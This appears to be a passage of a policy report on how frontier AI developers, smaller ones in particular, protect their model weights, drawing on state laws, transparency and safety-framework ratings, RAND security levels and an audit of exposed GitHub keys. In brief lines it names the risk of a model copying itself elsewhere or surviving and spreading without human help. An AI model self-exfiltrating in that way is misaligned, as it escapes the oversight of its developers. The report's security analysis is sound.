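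Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as closely tracking SB 53. The amendments adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the law requires a company to publish a framework that explains its cybersecurity practices. New York thus seems to have moved, like the EU, from an outside standard to one the developer largely sets for itself.

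New York's version could still become stricter, because it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The department could define adequate protection for weights, though any such rule would probably reach startups only indirectly, for instance if banks began asking all their AI suppliers to meet it.

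### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises from large companies. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

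Those standards could matter more for weight security than the auditors, because an auditor needs something to check a company against. It is not yet clear whether the standards will cover weights, or the copies that customers hold. Neither Mistral nor any other startup of its size is among the six.

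## What smaller developers disclose and how outsiders rate them

No AI law obliges a company like Mistral to tell the public how well it protects its weights. Outsiders rely on what companies publish, on ratings of those publications, and on the passwords and keys that programmers accidentally leave in public code. As of December 2025, Mistral, Cohere, Magic and Naver do not appear to have named a RAND security level that they met. The exposed keys are the only direct evidence of weak protection, and most of the companies that exposed them are anonymous.

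### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Indicator 56 covers whether a developer discloses how it prevents theft or unauthorised release of its weights. A company earns the point by describing specific measures, such as encrypting stored weights or checking which employees have accessed them, or by disclosing that it takes none. Because the indicator rewards disclosure, a company with no protection could score as well on it as one that keeps its weights on an isolated network.

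Stanford CRFM awarded Mistral the point based on its terms of service and a web page about the company's general safeguards. The terms call model weights "highly confidential", require stringent security measures and acknowledge watermarking. They suggest that Mistral expects clients who hold weights to keep them secret, but the Miqu leak showed that a contract and a watermark are weak defences against copying.

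Mistral did not submit a report to the index, so the researchers compiled one from public sources, using an AI agent to help search. The point therefore reflects what they could find, and Mistral may have stronger measures that it has not disclosed.

Mistral disclosed little else. Its total score was about 17 out of 100, judging from the average Wan and colleagues give for the bottom three companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that Mistral's score fell 37 points from 2024, the largest drop of any company, although stricter indicators may explain part of it.

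Some other small developers did much better, so small companies are evidently not more secretive as a rule. Writer scored about 73 and AI21 Labs 66, behind only IBM's 95, but Midjourney scored 14, level with xAI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in a middle group that averaged 36.

These totals give only hints about which other companies earned the theft point. IBM missed five points, one of which no company earned, so it very probably earned the theft point. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except two, neither of which concerns weights, so it did at least as well as OpenAI on theft. A low total doesn't establish whether a company earned the theft point, as Mistral's result shows.

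The point would also mean little for IBM, AI21 Labs, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which entered the index with open-weight models whose weights are already public. Mistral entered Medium 3, a closed-weight model, so weight theft is a relevant concern there.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, rated all twelve frameworks. It lists Mistral among six companies that had promised a framework but not published one, so Mistral has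 no score.

The study uses 65 criteria, most of them unrelated to weight security. The relevant ones concern "containment", meaning security measures that stop people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself elsewhere. Precise descriptions of the measures count for 60% of the containment score, and proof that they are sufficient counts for 40%. Amazon scored 90% for description and 50% for proof, which gives 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. A company's score for strong checking by an outside party could replace this weighted score if it were higher, but no company's was.

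The table has a separate criterion for whether the company states what its security should achieve, because companies often set a clear target without clearly describing how they will reach it, or the reverse.

| Developer | Stated target | Measures described | Proof they suffice | Containment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller developers** | | | | |
| G42 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| Cohere | 25% | 25% | 10% | 19% |
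| Magic | 50% | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Larger developers** | | | | |
| Amazon | 50% | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 10% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The four smaller developers scored about 15% on average, and the eight larger ones about 34%. But Meta and xAI scored below Cohere, so money and staff do not guarantee a detailed framework. The smaller group is a poor sample of startups because only Cohere and Magic are startups. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Naver is one of South Korea's largest internet companies.

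G42 got the best result among the smaller developers, but SaferAI, which rated it, had also helped write its framework. The result therefore needs particular caution, even though Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous.

The scale is coarse, with only 25%, 50% and 75% available in the middle range, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might disagree about which score applies. If they had given Cohere 50% for description instead of 25%, its containment score would have risen from 19% to 34%, the same as G42's.

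The larger limitation is that the ratings cover only documents. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and did not assess whether the measures were any good. A startup with excellent security and a two-page framework would score badly. Amazon came first partly because it wrote nearly three pages about its security, including its encryption standards. Unlike most startups, it has a commercial reason to describe its protections at length, because it sells many of them to its cloud customers.

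### Magic's conditional pledge

Magic, a startup that builds AI for programmers, has promised to adopt security measures based on RAND's 2024 report, but only "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. As METR quotes the policy, those tasks are cyberattacks, automated AI research, surviving and spreading without human help, and potentially helping to make biological weapons.

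If that happens, Magic will limit which employees can reach its weights, code and training systems. It will also introduce controls that make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers, and eventually for states too. It has promised neither measure before then, so it would not be breaking its word if every employee could read the weights today. Magic may already have done some of this work, and its policy says it will put particular emphasis on information security.

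The case for Magic's pledge is much the same as for the EU code's exemption for weaker models, and the main objection to both is timing. Stelling and colleagues note that Magic commits to testing every quarter, so a model could have a dangerous skill for almost three months before anyone at the company knew. Magic would then have to strengthen its security, but it would have no deadline for finishing. The company concedes that its other safeguards, such as training its models to refuse harmful requests, generally work only while the models are securely in its possession.

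An earlier trigger would remove much of this problem. OpenAI's framework requires extra protection during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach its highest danger level. Magic could promise to start work when a model gets halfway to the worrying score, or before it trains a much larger one. That would still require nothing of the company while its models were weak.

### The levels that companies state

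The table compares five smaller developers with three large ones. It shows their published positions as of December 2025 unless it gives another date. Several of the companies may have revised their policies since then, and Anthropic did so in February 2026.

| Developer | RAND level or nearest equivalent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None published | No framework |
| Cohere | None published, only a list of controls | Describes the controls as in place |
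| Magic | Roughly SL3, and later SL4 or above | Promised if its models prove dangerous |
| G42 | Its own four levels, of which the top three mention state-backed attackers | Aims for a level that depends on the model |
| Naver | Nothing published on weight security | None |
| Anthropic | ASL-3, roughly SL3 | Says it has applied this since May 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | Recommends the levels |
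| OpenAI | No level, but six groups of security practices | Requires them for models with "High" capability |

Of the eight, only Anthropic both describes the attackers its security should stop and says it has put that standard into effect. The standard, ASL-3, is the third of Anthropic's own safety levels. It covers criminal gangs, corporate spies, terrorists and employees, but it covers states only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. This is close to RAND's OC3, the grade of attacker that SL3 should stop. Anthropic said all its earlier models had used the weaker ASL-2. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that the move to ASL-3 included restrictions on outbound network traffic to help detect and prevent theft, much like the output limits RAND proposes at SL3.

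Even this claim is weaker than it looks because, according to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic relaxed the protection ASL-3 required against the most sophisticated insiders one week before it released the first model that needed ASL-3. The label stayed the same, so an outsider would have noticed the change only by comparing two versions of the policy.

Security level numbers are not comparable between organisations. G42's level 2 should make it highly unlikely that any malicious organisation, including a state-sponsored one, could obtain the weights. RAND does not expect a company to stop even routine state operations until SL4. A client who assumed "level 2" meant the same thing in both documents would badly misjudge one of them. G42's wording is also far more ambitious than its evidence, which Stelling and colleagues scored at 10%.

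Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale, which makes its policy easier to interpret. The company recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and SL3 for models that could speed up AI research. It recommends SL4 for models that could automate that research, but says the whole field must adopt it. That condition lets the company forgo SL4 if a single competitor refuses. The recommendations do not show which level Google DeepMind has reached.

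Cohere's list is the most informative statement from a startup. It includes multi-factor login, access that expires when a task is done, simulated break-ins and stricter limits on who can access unreleased weights. Most of these measures belong to SL1 or SL2. Cohere does not say how many people have access or whether anyone can copy the weights, so the list is consistent with SL2 but does not show that Cohere meets it.

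Nearly all of these policies concern the developer's own systems. Among the passages on weight security that METR collected, including those from smaller developers, only Anthropic's explicitly covers copies held elsewhere. It requires the company to document how models in a partner's environment will meet the same criteria. If properly enforced, a rule like that would do more to guard against another leak like Miqu than anything else in the frameworks.

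### Keys left in public code

Security researchers can test some of a company's defences without its cooperation. Programmers often publish code on GitHub and sometimes forget to remove the passwords or access keys it uses. A stolen key can be more useful than a stolen password because software usually accepts a key without a second check.

In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz looked for such keys at the private companies on Forbes magazine's AI 50 list. Its *Exposure Report* found that 65% had exposed at least one key that Wiz verified. The percentage applies to slightly fewer than 50 companies because Wiz left out a few with no presence on GitHub.

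An ordinary scan checks the code that a company currently shows on its main GitHub page. Wiz searched further:

1. It read old versions of the code, deleted copies, short code snippets and the logs of automated jobs.
2. It looked for people connected with each company, for example by their contributions or usernames, and searched their personal accounts too.
3. It looked for types of key that standard scanners often miss, including those for AI services such as Groq and Cohere.

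One company had no public code, but Wiz still found a key through its 14 members on GitHub. Another had 60 public repositories and 28 members, and Wiz found nothing exposed, which suggests that a startup can avoid the problem with good habits.

In the most serious case, Wiz found a Hugging Face key in a deleted copy of an unnamed company's code. The key gave access to about 1,000 private models, and anyone who found it could probably have downloaded their weights without breaking into anything. Wiz also found employees' keys at the same company that exposed training data for many private models. It did not report that anyone had misused the keys.

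Some exposed keys are less dangerous. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, exposed keys that could be used to list and manage members of its organisation on one service. The voice company ElevenLabs exposed a key to its own product. Both fixed the problem promptly. But almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies reached no one or got no reply. Monitoring an email address for such warnings would be one of the cheapest security improvements a startup could make.

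Wiz has a commercial interest in these results because it sells security software. In the report, it urges companies to scan for secrets, and the page ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Wiz also began with the hypothesis that any AI company with enough code on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets". By May 2026, Google Cloud was promoting Wiz alongside its own services (D'Souza and Belfiore, 2026), and Google competes with some of the companies on the list. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) repeated the headline figure but did not independently confirm it.

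The finding is still credible, because a company that received a warning could easily have disputed it, and Wiz describes LangChain's and ElevenLabs' keys in some detail. But the 65% figure is easy to misread. The list includes cloud and software companies as well as model developers, so 65% is not the share of AI labs whose weights were exposed. The list also leaves out public companies such as Microsoft and Meta, so it cannot show that startups are more careless than public companies. And the figure counts a company that exposed one minor key the same as the company that exposed 1,000 models.

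The scan can reveal weaknesses that the frameworks cannot. A company might truthfully describe its encryption and access rules while an employee's old code gives a stranger a way around them. But a clean result is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because Wiz could not see the companies' internal networks, night-time monitoring or customers' servers.

### Secrecy and verification

Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences fully. An intruder who knows which software monitors the network can practise avoiding it, and one who knows that a startup has no security staff at night will attack then. Leaked knowledge of Anthropic's habits helped people get into its Mythos preview. Revealing such details is riskier for a startup than for a large company because a startup has fewer layers of defence behind the one it describes. Even naming a security level can help attackers, since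 a criminal gang that reads "we meet SL2" can infer that it would probably succeed.

Security engineers have long held that a good defence should work even if the attacker knows how it is built, as long as the keys stay secret. That holds for encryption, and Amazon probably lost nothing by naming the standard it uses. It holds less well for monitoring, which relies partly on surprise. So developers have a case for withholding alert rules, staff rotas and the location of copies, but hardly any for hiding that the weights are encrypted.

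Keeping quiet about its security also protects a startup less than it might hope. In early 2024, nobody would have expected a company as small as Mistral to be able to stop a state intelligence agency. Attackers can test a company's defences in private, but a regulator or a bank choosing a supplier usually cannot.

Security claims that nobody has checked are easy to make, however. xAI states in its framework that its security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker, which would put it near SL3. The framework does not describe the measures, and Stelling and colleagues gave it zero for containment. They also note that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying report on test results promised in the framework.

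A startup's own claim that it protects its weights well is weak evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all startups protect their weights well, and 95% of those startups and 80% of the rest claim to. The claim then raises the chance that a startup is well protected from 50% to only 54%. If an auditor instead passes 95% of the well-protected startups and 10% of the rest, a pass raises the chance to 90%.

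Unchecked statements can still be useful if they are specific. Customers and courts can hold a company to a specific promise, and readers can compare successive versions to see when the company has lowered its standards. Vague wording is common and has neither benefit. Meta, for instance, promises to prevent theft of its most dangerous models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

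The two arguments can be partly reconciled, because a company can show an auditor what it hides from the public. RAND has outlined several ways to govern AI security, including an industry consortium that certifies companies and a government programme that authorises developers for federal use. Either would let an expert inspect the details and publish only the result. Among the twelve frameworks, G42's and Anthropic's commit most firmly to outside review, though mostly of whether the company follows its framework. No company scored above 25% for having outsiders verify that its containment measures are strong enough.

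Companies can also disclose only part of their security measures. In a report on catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic includes about two pages on weight security, with a list of notable controls, and redacts another appendix entirely. Without giving an intruder much help, a startup could use a single page to state what kind of attacker it plans for, which models this covers, whether customers hold copies, and who last checked its security and when.

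A startup may struggle to afford an audit, but a bank that wants a copy of the weights could reasonably pay for an inspection of both companies, because the copy on the bank's servers needs checking too. Until such an inspection takes place, if a smaller developer discloses nothing about its security, the fairest conclusion is that its security is unknown. Silence does not prove weakness, but a client or regulator should not credit the company with protection that no outsider has seen.
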